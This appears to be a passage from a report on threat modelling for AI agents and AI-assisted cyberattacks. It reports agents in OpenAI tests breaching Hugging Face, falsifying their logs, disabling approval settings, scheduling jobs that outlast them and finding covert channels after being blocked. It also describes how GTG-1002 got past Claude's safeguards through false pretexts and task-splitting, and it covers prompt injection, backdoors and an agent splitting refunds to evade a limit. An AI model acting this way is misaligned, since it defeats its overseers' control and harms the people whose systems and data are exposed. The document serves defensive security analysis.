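Few systems require approval before an agent reads a file, even though reading a confidential one cannot be undone. An agent may also be able to change the approval setting. In one of the flagged cases that Socket lists, Astra enabled every available action, turned off approval for individual actions, and then scheduled an automated job. The approval setting has to be stored where the agent's account cannot change it.

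#### Action logs

A log records every tool call, with the agent's identity, the time and the result. Staff or a monitoring program can use it to notice trouble and reconstruct events later, though the log itself doesn't stop anything. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company already had such monitors but had not applied them to these tests.

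A clinic agent's logs contain patient data, so they need protection too. They also grow faster than people can read them, so other AI systems do some of the reading, and those systems make mistakes. The logs must come from a system the agent can't write to, because the agents in July put so much effort into falsifying their records. Chains of thought also provide evidence, but OpenAI itself sees a need for ways to check alignment beyond reading them.

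OpenAI's greater weakness was how people responded to the evidence. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the staff who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

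#### Revocation

When something goes wrong, the organisation has to cancel the agent's permissions and stop it. This can take seconds if the agent has its own identity and short-lived tokens. Stopping the agent interrupts its work, however, and may leave only half of a batch of appointments moved. An automatic shutdown will sometimes cause this disruption when nothing is wrong.

An organisation can also revoke only what it knows about. Scheduled jobs, accounts on other companies' websites and copies of data can outlast the agent that created them. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident over an outage the agents had caused. It blocked one of their routes, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, which also happened to erase their earlier messages. It then restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet.

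## Attackers who use AI: speed, cost and scale

The fifth assumption is that attacks require skilled human labour. It concerns the attacker's tools, so it matters even to an organisation that uses no AI.

### When an attack pays

Threat models rank attackers by skill, time and money. RAND's five security levels combine all three. Under such a ranking, a small clinic can usually ignore an attack that would take an expert several weeks, because the expert has more valuable targets.

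AI reduces the skill, time and money an attacker needs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grades a test task as expert if a person would need ten or more years of cybersecurity experience to complete it. No model could complete any expert tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. An agent can also work day and night on many targets at once. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, on tasks both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download, cost $0.28. Some criminals pay less than the list price because underground services resell stolen access to commercial models, according to Network Security Magazine's *Google Finds Hackers Using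 AI Agents to Build and Run Exploits*.

For an attacker who wants money, an attack pays when

p · G > C

where p is the chance of success, G the gain if it succeeds, and C the cost of trying. Suppose a criminal could extort $10,000 from the clinic by encrypting its records. A skilled person needs 20 hours to attempt the break-in and charges $100 an hour. An AI agent needs $100 worth of computing and one hour of supervision, but it is clumsier and succeeds half as often. These numbers are invented for illustration.

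| | Skilled person | Supervised AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt (C) | $2,000 | $200 |
| Chance of success (p) | 10% | 5% |
| Expected gain from the clinic (p · G) | $1,000 | $500 |
| Expected profit | −$1,000 | $300 |
| Smallest gain worth trying for (C / p) | $20,000 | $4,000 |

The agent's owner attacks the clinic that the skilled person leaves alone. Every other organisation that could pay between $4,000 and $20,000 also becomes a worthwhile target, and small organisations far outnumber large ones. Attacking 1,000 such clinics by hand would take 20,000 hours, or about ten working years. With agents, it would take 1,000 hours of supervision and yield an expected profit of $300,000.

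AI doesn't reduce every cost. The criminal still has to collect and launder the ransom and avoid arrest, and if this adds $400 to each attempt, attacking the clinic is unprofitable again. The inequality fits spies poorly, since they want information and are often shorter of trained staff than of money. The labour AI saves lets them pursue more targets at once.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-documented case of such a saving is an espionage campaign from September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

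The operators connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to freely available tools such as network scanners and password crackers. To get past the model's training against harmful requests, they claimed to work for security companies testing their clients' defences. They also split each intrusion into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. A typical intrusion went as follows.

1. A person entered the name of a target.
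2. Claude mapped the target's systems, found a weakness, and wrote and tested an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. In Anthropic's example, Claude spent one to four hours on an intrusion up to the first foothold.
3. Before Claude used the exploit, a person reviewed its findings and approved the attack, which took two to ten minutes.
4. Claude broke in, collected passwords, tried them on other systems and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. One database took two to six hours.
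5. A person spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to take.

On these figures, the agent worked about 20 to 30 minutes for every minute of human attention, so one operator could in principle supervise about 20 intrusions at once. The actual number was probably lower because the operators had to check Claude's results. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

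Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It based this on the pace and volume of requests, which measure how much work Claude did but are a poor guide to how difficult it was. People chose the targets, built the software around the model and made the main decisions. Anthropic sees only what happens on its own service. Its report contains no indicators of compromise, so other companies can't search their networks for the same intruders or check Anthropic's account.

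The report concludes that less experienced groups may now be able to carry out attacks on this scale. The campaign is weak evidence for that, because GTG-1002 was well resourced and professionally organised, but it does show that AI can multiply the work of capable attackers. Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, was more cautious about the year as a whole. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, Mandiant wrote in March 2026 that it did not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Both assessments can be right, because a handful of intrusions is a very small share of a year's breaches.

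By November 2026, Google researchers had found an unprotected server running exploit_agent, a program that carried out attacks "without a human in the loop", which they said they had not seen before. The program compared popular website software before and after each security fix to work out what the fix had repaired, then wrote an exploit and used it on sites that had not yet updated. The server also held data stolen from victims. The operator seemed particularly interested in French media and education websites, and a school's website would rarely be worth an expert's time. Four days before Google's report, the FBI had warned of ARTEX, a free AI hacking kit that attackers had used against organisations including banks and government departments.

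### What a simulated network can measure

Investigators usually learn only of attacks that someone noticed, so real cases give little idea of how often an AI attacker succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute measures this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. To take over the network, an attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which the Institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

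In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed all the steps in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

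The ranges are easier to attack than well-defended networks because the attacker starts with access, nobody is watching, there is no defensive software, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has got it inside, and that its chances against well-defended ones are unknown. That uncertainty offers limited reassurance to a clinic, whose network may well be small and weakly defended. In April AISI said it would build ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to intruders, but by late November it had listed no results from them on its blog.

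Tests by the security company Ensign InfoSecurity also leave uncertainty about the later stages of an attack. According to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*, all ten models that Ensign tested broke into its system, which the company called trivial. At least half of them then struggled to steal login details and move between machines consistently.

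Scores on the ranges could also understate what attackers can do, because the Institute limited each run to 100 million tokens and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. Models have also improved quickly on shorter tasks. In February 2026, the Institute calculated that the length of task a model completes 80 percent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The Institute warns that only six of its tasks take a person eight hours or more, and that the best models solve nearly all of them, so the tests can no longer measure those models' limit.

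### Project Glasswing

Defenders can use the same abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public but gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws in that software before attackers had a comparable model. A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that these organisations had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws of all severities in its own systems. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

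These numbers don't show how much of the gain came from the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from developing an exploit for it. On about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage in finding flaws is less clear. Serious flaws published by 21 large organisations in May 2026 were 262 percent above the 2025 level, but Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

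In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He also objects that Anthropic withholds the details of its findings. Anthropic argues that publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers. As a partial remedy, the company publishes a hash of each finding's details, so that outsiders can later check that it had the finding when it said it did.

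Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined this public record for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. Among findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3 percent those ratings. Anthropic's summary page counted 421 repaired flaws, but its detailed list showed 202. Anthropic lowered some totals in November because many reported findings were duplicates (*About this dashboard*, 2026). The headline figures are therefore best read as rough upper estimates of serious flaws, though outside firms confirmed that most of the findings in a sample they reviewed were real.

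### From discovery to an installed patch

Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone repairs it and they install the repair. If an AI model finds a flaw in an open-source component of the clinic's booking website, for example, the website remains vulnerable until the clinic installs a repaired version.

1. **Confirmation.** Someone has to reproduce the flaw, judge its severity and write a report. Anthropic (2026) had 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software on its list by 2 November, of which six outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. The company names this human review as the step that limits its pace.
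2. **Disclosure.** The finder tells the component's maintainers privately. By convention, the details stay secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner.
3. **Repair.** The maintainers, who are often volunteers, write and test a patch. For serious flaws found by Mythos Preview this took two weeks on average in the first month of Glasswing. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.
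4. **Installation.** The clinic has to learn of the patch, check that its website still works with it, and install it. The median organisation took 43 days in the latest edition of an annual industry study, up from 32, as The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* reports. Gekker and colleagues name distribution, integration, organisational capacity and cost as reasons why available fixes go unused.

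Attackers also learn from the patch. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of the component, and the changed lines point to the flaw. This takes much less searching than finding an unknown flaw, which is why exploit_agent worked from published fixes. According to the same newspaper, the average time before attackers exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to under seven days in 2025. If the clinic is typical, it is exposed for about five weeks after attackers have a working exploit. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different sets of organisations and the newspaper reports them second-hand.

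Attacks can also begin before a patch is released. With AI assistance, a researcher took one week to find PHP2Shell, a set of critical flaws in a programming language that about 70 percent of websites use. The vulnerable code was more than ten years old. The language's developers released a patch on 21 October 2026, but a cloud provider had detected an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October. After the announcement, Cloudflare saw the number of attempts rise into the millions. It is unclear whether those attackers used AI.

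Repair has fallen well behind discovery in the open-source part of Glasswing. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 97, according to figures Coopersmith (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and they had patched 629. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three, so the number without a known patch grew from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if nobody found another flaw. Many of these flaws are minor, and Anthropic probably misses some patches that maintainers publish without an announcement, but the gap is too large for these factors to explain fully.

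Companies patch flaws much faster when the code is their own. Anthropic says customers of its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, because they didn't have to wait for volunteers or coordinate with outsiders.

### How long restricted access might help

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, and AI companies' safety policies set the capability thresholds at which such measures apply. The head start lasts until attackers can get a comparable model without restrictions, most likely an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw downloaded copies, monitor the people using them, or ban those people the way Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts.

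In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On AISI's shorter tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February. On its cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, but AISI considers this weaker evidence because there are few ranges. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests, and when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, repeating the request a few times was enough to get it to comply.

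If the same delay applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would catch up with it between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat so large a jump. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the newest open-weight model AISI has assessed, was ahead of GLM-5.2 in July but still far behind the leading American models at developing exploits. Kimi K3 assisted with attacks without refusing.

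Four to seven months is long enough to deal with a single serious flaw, since a patch takes two weeks and installing it takes 43 days, or about two months in total. But four to seven months is far too short to clear the open-source backlog at the present pace, so restricted access helps most if the people who have it choose carefully what to repair first.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

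Those who expect attackers to gain more from AI than defenders point out that an attacker needs only one working route, while a defender has to close all of them. Mistakes also do more harm to defenders. An attacker whose exploit fails can move on to the next target, but a hospital may have to cancel appointments if it installs a faulty patch, so it spends days testing first. AI speeds up the attacker's work at every stage where it is easy to try again after a failure. It does less for a defender who is waiting for a volunteer to write a patch, or for a small organisation that has no staff to install one.

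AI may favor defenders, who have their own source code and network plans, can search for flaws before releasing a product, and may get the best models first. When the UK AI Security Institute had several models examine its own systems, every model found something worth fixing. When maintainers fix a flaw, they also remove it for every user who updates, whereas an attacker has to break into each target separately. The single minor flaw found in curl supports this view, although curl's maintainer cited it as a reason to doubt the model. If a program can reach a point where a much stronger model finds almost nothing, defenders can get ahead and stay ahead, at least until new code adds new flaws.

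AI attackers also have weaknesses. In a study by the security company Horizon3, 21 models fell for decoys such as fake login details 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for human hackers. A decoy costs little and raises an alarm when someone interacts with it. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* summarises reports that agents can also reveal themselves through sudden bursts of activity, and that many of their attacks succeed only because of basic security gaps. But Horizon3's chief executive, who recommends decoys as a defence, concedes that a capable attacker may recognise them, and the next generation of models may be harder to fool.

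Anthropic expects defenders to benefit eventually, but it expects attackers to have an advantage while flaws are found quickly and patched slowly. The company sells its models to defenders, so it has an interest in predicting that they will benefit. The evidence so far better supports its prediction about attackers. They are exploiting flaws sooner and organisations are taking longer to install patches, although both trends began before the models of 2026 and AI may explain only part of them. However, there has been no general catastrophe. GPT-5.5 matched an early version of Mythos Preview on several tests, and Epoch AI reports sceptics' observation that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch.

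Better measurements could settle much of this. Tests on cyber ranges with active defences would show whether the success rates of 2026 hold up when defenders can detect the attacks. Repeated scans of the same code with stronger models would show whether serious flaws run out. The most direct evidence would come from comparing break-in rates at small organisations that install patches within a week with those at similar organisations that take the usual six weeks. If both rates rise together, prompt patching no longer protects these organisations, but if only the slower group's rate rises, the advice to patch promptly still works for those who can follow it.

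## Revising the threat model, and what carries over from traditional practice

A security team that accepts these changes still has to write a threat model for its own system, and most of the methods for doing so predate LLMs. Applying them to a single agent shows how much they cover.

### Four questions and six kinds of threat

The usual procedure consists of four questions. Infosecurity Magazine takes them from the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement of principles for the practice.

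1. *What are we working on?* The team draws the system's components, the data that flows between them and the trust boundaries.
2. *What can go wrong?* It looks for threats to each part of the drawing.
3. *What are we going to do about it?* It chooses protections, or decides to live with a threat.
4. *Did we do a good enough job?* It tests the protections and looks for gaps.

For the second question, many teams use STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat whose initials form its name. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg drew it up in 1999, and Microsoft made it popular.

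- **Spoofing** is pretending to be someone else.
- **Tampering** is changing data or programs without permission.
- **Repudiation** is denying an action when nobody can prove who did it.
- **Information disclosure** is revealing data to someone who should not see it.
- **Denial of service** is making a system unusable.
- **Elevation of privilege** is gaining rights that one should not have.

Tampering, disclosure and denial of service threaten the three classic security aims of integrity, confidentiality and availability, respectively. The team asks whether any of the six threats could occur at each component and arrow in its diagram.

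### The pharmacy's support agent

Suppose an online pharmacy has an agent answer the 300 emails it receives each day about its orders. Shostack + Associates' *Strategy for threat modeling AI* distinguishes between companies that train their own model, companies that run one they have downloaded, and companies that call one over the internet. The pharmacy calls a model over the internet, so it never sees the model's weights or training data.

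The agent reads each email and its attachments, which are often photographs of damaged parcels. It can look up any order, send a reply, and refund up to 200 euros to the card used for payment. Ordinary software rejects any single refund above that limit but does not track the total refunded. A fraudster who places 40 orders of 150 euros each and persuades the agent to refund them all gets 6,000 euros' worth of medicine for free.

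The order records are more sensitive than the money, since a list of someone's medicines often reveals their illnesses. The table lists the main threats to these and other assets, and the trust boundary where each one arises.

| Threat | Asset | Trust boundary | STRIDE category | Found with STRIDE? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger forges a customer's email address and asks what she ordered | Order records | Customer to agent | Spoofing | Yes |
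| An intruder changes delivery addresses in the database | Order records | Office network to database | Tampering | Yes |
| A customer disputes a refund, and no log shows which email led to it | Refund money | Agent to payment service | Repudiation | Yes |
| A programmer leaves the agent's payment password in the source code | Refund money | Agent to payment service | Information disclosure | Yes |
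| Someone sends thousands of long attachments, so real customers wait | Support service | Customer to agent | Denial of service | Yes |
| An email claims to come from the manager and announces a more generous refund rule | Refund money | Customer to agent | Spoofing | If reinterpreted |
| Hidden text in an attachment makes the agent send out another customer's orders | Order records | Customer to agent | Elevation of privilege | If reinterpreted |
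| Someone poisons the provider's training data and plants a backdoor | Model's behaviour | Provider to pharmacy | Tampering | If reinterpreted |
| The agent settles a 350-euro claim with two refunds of 175 euros | Refund money | Agent to payment service | None | No |
| The agent makes up a dosage in a reply | Customers' health | Agent to customer | None | No |
| The agent refuses more refunds to customers who make spelling mistakes | Fair treatment | Agent to customer | None | No |
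| Staff stop checking refunds because nearly all of them are correct | Refund money | Agent to staff | None | No |

The three threats in the middle have familiar names but don't fit the usual meaning. Elevation of privilege normally means that an attacker's account gains rights through a bug. Here the sender of the attachment gains no rights, because the agent acts as a confused deputy and uses its own rights on the sender's behalf. A team will find this threat only if it assumes that any text the agent reads may influence how the agent uses its rights. The pharmacy can check which address the false manager's email came from, but the model has no reliable way to check the claim in the body of the message. The poisoning happens on someone else's premises, possibly before the pharmacy has drawn a diagram of its system.

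A system diagram is also weaker here because the most important trust boundary, between the pharmacy's standing instructions and the customer's email, lies inside the model's input, where the team can't put a dependable check.

People also disagree about how to label threats. For example, AI Void's *Introduction to AI Threat Modeling* classifies prompt injection as tampering. The disagreement matters little as long as somebody finds the threat.

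The last four threats have no category because STRIDE describes what an attacker does, and these threats don't require an attacker. Some are not new. Retailers know of cashiers who split a payment to stay under a limit, and pharmacists have always worried about wrong dosages. The auditor or the head pharmacist used to handle those problems, so the security team could leave them out of its threat model.

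### Tests that never quite finish

An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine makes a more basic complaint, that STRIDE assumes deterministic software while an LLM can respond differently each time. This doesn't seem to be a problem for the second question, since a team can list what might go wrong with an unpredictable component as easily as with a predictable one. It is a problem for the fourth, whether the defences work. A programmer can show from the code that a parameterised query stops SQL injection, but the pharmacy can only send its agent hostile emails and count how many succeed.

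Even a perfect score, such as the one in Anthropic's 129 browsing scenarios, leaves room for failures. After n independent tests with no successful attacks, the true rate of successful attacks could plausibly be as high as 3/n, or 0.3 percent after 1,000 tests. If the pharmacy receives ten hostile emails a day, a 0.3 percent rate would mean about one successful attack a month. This calculation assumes that real attackers write the same sort of emails as the testers, but attackers who adapt to a defence will write different ones.

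### Starting from what an attacker can touch

In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), who work at the chip company Intel, propose a method that begins with assets. They object that with existing catalogues, a team has to check whether each attack is possible in its own system, then repeat the whole job when somebody publishes a new attack. They define eight types of asset, which the pharmacy could fill in as follows.

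| Asset type | In the pharmacy's system |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Emails, attachments, order records, standing instructions, descriptions of tools |
| Outputs | Replies and refund requests |
| Output details or explanations | The reasons the model gives for a refund |
| Datasets | The provider's training data |
| Model parameters | The weights, on the provider's servers |
| Hyperparameters | The provider's choices about the model's design and training |
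| Validation or monitoring criteria | The rule for when staff receive an alert about refunds |
| Validation or monitoring results | Records of which test emails fooled the agent |

The last row is useful because a team might otherwise leave a file of emails that fooled the agent in a shared folder with other test reports, where someone could use it to learn how to rob the pharmacy.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues replace confidentiality, integrity and availability with nine capabilities an attacker may have. An attacker may be able to read all of an asset, read part of it, infer something about it, or only observe that someone is using it. An attacker may also be able to change the asset freely, change it within limits, influence it through something else, contribute to it, or withhold it.

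To contribute means to add data to an asset without being able to read the asset, which is rare in conventional systems and common in AI. A customer contributes to the model's input because she fully controls her own email but can't see the standing instructions. She can therefore influence the output, which controls refunds. A poisoner likewise contributes when he adds documents to a training set he has never seen.

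The method has four steps before the team turns to protections.

1. For each stage, from collecting data to running the model, the team lists the assets and what each known vulnerability would let an attacker do to them.
2. For components from outside, it writes down what it assumes attackers could have done to them earlier, and why. A supplier's reputation or a provenance record can justify a milder assumption.
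3. It breaks every known attack down into the least an attacker needs.
4. It compares the lists. An attack is possible if the attacker can obtain everything it requires.

A backdoor attack, for example, requires an attacker who can contribute to the training data and make limited changes to what the model later reads. Anyone who can email the pharmacy meets the second requirement. Whether the attack is possible therefore depends entirely on what the pharmacy assumes about its provider, and under this method the pharmacy has to write that assumption down. When researchers discover a new attack, the pharmacy adds that attack's requirements and keeps the rest of the analysis.

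Intel's researchers apply the method to a document-retrieval system and a coding agent, but they don't compare it with STRIDE or any other method on the same system, so it is unclear how much more a team would find with it. The paper's examples of validation criteria also repeat its examples of inputs word for word, apparently by mistake. The method still looks for an adversary who gains power over assets, so a team using it would miss the split refund unless they thought of listing the agent itself.

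### Catalogues of attacks

Other methods help a team find threats it might not think of. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of what intruders do at each stage of an attack, and a counterpart for AI called ATLAS. Because ATLAS is organised by stages, it helps a team consider how attackers prepare. Someone who wants to rob the pharmacy might first place a few orders, complain about them, and study which complaints the agent accepts. A team that expects this can watch for customers who complain unusually often, well before a more costly attempt.

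Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) collected 93 threats in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*. Of these, 26 came from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. They report several that ATLAS lacked, including the theft of commercial LLMs through repeated queries, so ATLAS is incomplete. The total is less impressive than it looks, because more than half of the threats come from the literature and the team used an LLM to extract the details from over 300 articles.

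NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning mainly provides a shared vocabulary. It sorts attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, much as Biggio and Roli did in 2017. For generative models, it adds the goal of misuse, in which an attacker gets the model to produce what its developer forbids. The pharmacy will find few new threats in the taxonomy but can use its terms to ask its provider precise questions.

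The list closest to the pharmacy's needs is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. It includes hijacking of an agent's goals, misuse of its tools, abuse of its identity, and rogue agents, the category that fits the split refund. Teams can combine such lists with older methods. For example, the program *STRIDE GPT* examines a company's code, drafts a STRIDE threat model, and extends it using OWASP's agentic list and ATLAS.

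Someone should check such drafts. In *PHANTOM-B* (2026), the consultant Adam Shostack recalls a trainee who thought an LLM's system diagram was "pretty good" although it contained no trust boundaries. Shostack keeps STRIDE for the whole system and adds eight prompts for the LLM part, covering prompt injection, invented answers, treating the model as a person, answers nobody can explain, training problems, over-reliance, missing security engineering and bias. Three of the pharmacy's last four threats are on this list. The list doesn't name the other, the refund split, but the over-reliance prompt covers what the model controls. Since the prompts are for companies that use a model, they offer little to those who train one.

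Shostack also rates ATLAS as hard to learn and his own list as easy to learn and use, and he notes that most of ATLAS's tactics overlap with ATT&CK's. He is judging his own work, and his firm sells training in threat modelling. But a pharmacy with two programmers can work through his eight prompts in an afternoon, and it probably can't do that with ATLAS.

### Putting the agent on the list of adversaries

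Gekker and colleagues want developers and operators to treat an AI system in their threat models as a possible attacker on the infrastructure that hosts it. They are mainly concerned with an agent that someone else directs, such as a criminal who has injected instructions or an employee who wants deniability. They add that most of the resulting work would also help if a model behaved this way without anyone directing it, as happened at Hugging Face in July.

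They propose a list of what such an attacker can and can't do. Besides its speed and its copies, an agent may not need to contact whoever directs it, which removes a signal defenders often look for, traffic between an intruder's program and an outside server. But it has no body, so it can't plug in a USB stick, follow an employee through a locked door or read a password in a notebook unless a person helps. They also call for exercises in which security teams try out hostile agents in a controlled setting, and for benchmarks of how agents behave under pressure to finish a task.

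The pharmacy can apply the idea without any of this by adding "the support agent" to its list of adversaries, next to "dishonest customer" and "dismissed employee", and going through STRIDE again. The agent could copy every order record, because the lookup tool doesn't check whose order it is. It could write to any customer in the pharmacy's name. It could also get round the refund limit by splitting a claim, which now counts as elevation of privilege. The team has used a 1999 checklist to find one of the threats it had missed, and only had to change its idea of who might attack. The checklist still misses the other three, because an error such as making up a dosage is not an attack.

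### The case that little has changed

Many practitioners think all this effort is misdirected. Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. The pharmacy fits this description. Its lookup tool probably returns any order because that was convenient for human staff, so for years any of them could have read a neighbour's prescriptions. Someone who knows nothing about LLMs could fix this by limiting each lookup to the orders of the customer who wrote, once she has confirmed her identity. Hidden text in an attachment then couldn't expose anyone else's records, whatever the model did.

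Real attackers also seem to ignore most of what researchers have discovered. Many research attacks on machine learning use the gradient, which shows how to change each part of an input to increase the model's error fastest. Computing it normally requires the model's weights. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), written by a group from universities and companies including Meta and Norton, points to abundant evidence that real attackers use simple tactics. Its material includes 100 phishing pages built to evade detection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that detect network intrusions, where outsiders have no access to the model and usually can't even query it.

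Catalogues of attacks, such as ATLAS, can make the practical danger look greater than it is. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases that ATLAS lists as real-world attacks. In some of them, academics attacked a working product without malice, and it is unclear who else would have a motive to do so.

Microsoft's experience is similar. Its AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, carried out 80 operations on 100 products from 2021 on, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. Of these, 45 percent were applications and features, 24 percent models, 16 percent plugins and 15 percent copilots. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws eight lessons from this work, including that attackers don't need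 to compute gradients to break an AI system. In a 2024 BlueHat India talk, *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications*, the team said that traditional failures still come first, even though prompt injection gets the attention, and gave the example of credentials in the source code of a Copilot product. Foundjem and colleagues likewise found that the most frequent flaws in machine learning software were denial of service, poor input checking and buffer overflows.

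*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), by Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the most thorough version of the objection. It argues that testing AI systems by attacking them is a branch of what cybersecurity red teams already do. An AI product is a model inside many layers of ordinary software, and attackers target the weakest layer. Red teams have already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected household devices. Flaws that can't be fully patched also have precedents. Spectre is a class of flaws in modern processors that nobody can fully repair, and the protocol that routes traffic between the internet's networks is insecure by design but too entrenched to replace. In both cases the industry patches known attacks, makes others harder and adds further layers of defence.

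Testing AI and conventional security separately can also leave flaws undetected. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on conventional red-teaming. None of the conventional papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning a system for weaknesses or exploiting ordinary software. Two such teams could both approve the pharmacy's agent, one because its servers are secure and the other because its model resists hostile emails, even though the lookup tool still returns everyone's orders.

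Finally, catalogues take time. In *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, Dandy describes engineers who spend an afternoon on a catalogue and keep arriving at threats they already knew from STRIDE. She works for Shostack's firm, which offers a shorter list, but the complaint is believable.

### How far the objection reaches

The objection is right about priorities. A company that leaves passwords in its code should fix that before it worries about backdoors. But the objection is less convincing if it means that nothing else is needed.

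The finding about gradients concerns classifiers, such as phishing detectors. With an LLM, the simple attack is often also the AI-specific one. Shostack gives the example of an expense claim with a note about a grandmother who always found it wiser to approve such claims than to argue. Writing such a note takes no mathematics, no access to the model and hardly any skill. If real attackers prefer simple tactics, as Apruzzese and colleagues maintain, the pharmacy should expect this kind of email.

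Microsoft's ranking has limits as well. The talk dates from 2024, when few products could take actions on their own, and only the company knows how it counted. How often a flaw turns up is also a poor guide to how long it lasts. A programmer can remove a password from source code and replace it the same day, but prompt injection remains after the team has fixed everything on the list.

The argument from inherited access fails when an agent needs that access to do its job. The pharmacy can restrict lookups, but the agent still has to read a customer's claim about a broken parcel and act on it. Access rules can't separate true claims from false ones. Human staff have the same difficulty, but a false claim that fools the agent will probably fool it again, and other people can copy it.

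Sinha and colleagues concede that AI fails in ways that are harder to predict and explain than ordinary bugs. They also accept that a threat model with the software itself as the adversary differs substantially from existing ones, although it resembles planning for insider threats. In 2025 they judged that misaligned systems appeared to pose very little risk or misbehaved only in artificial scenarios. The breaches of 2026 have made that judgement out of date, even though the agents were taking tests at the time.

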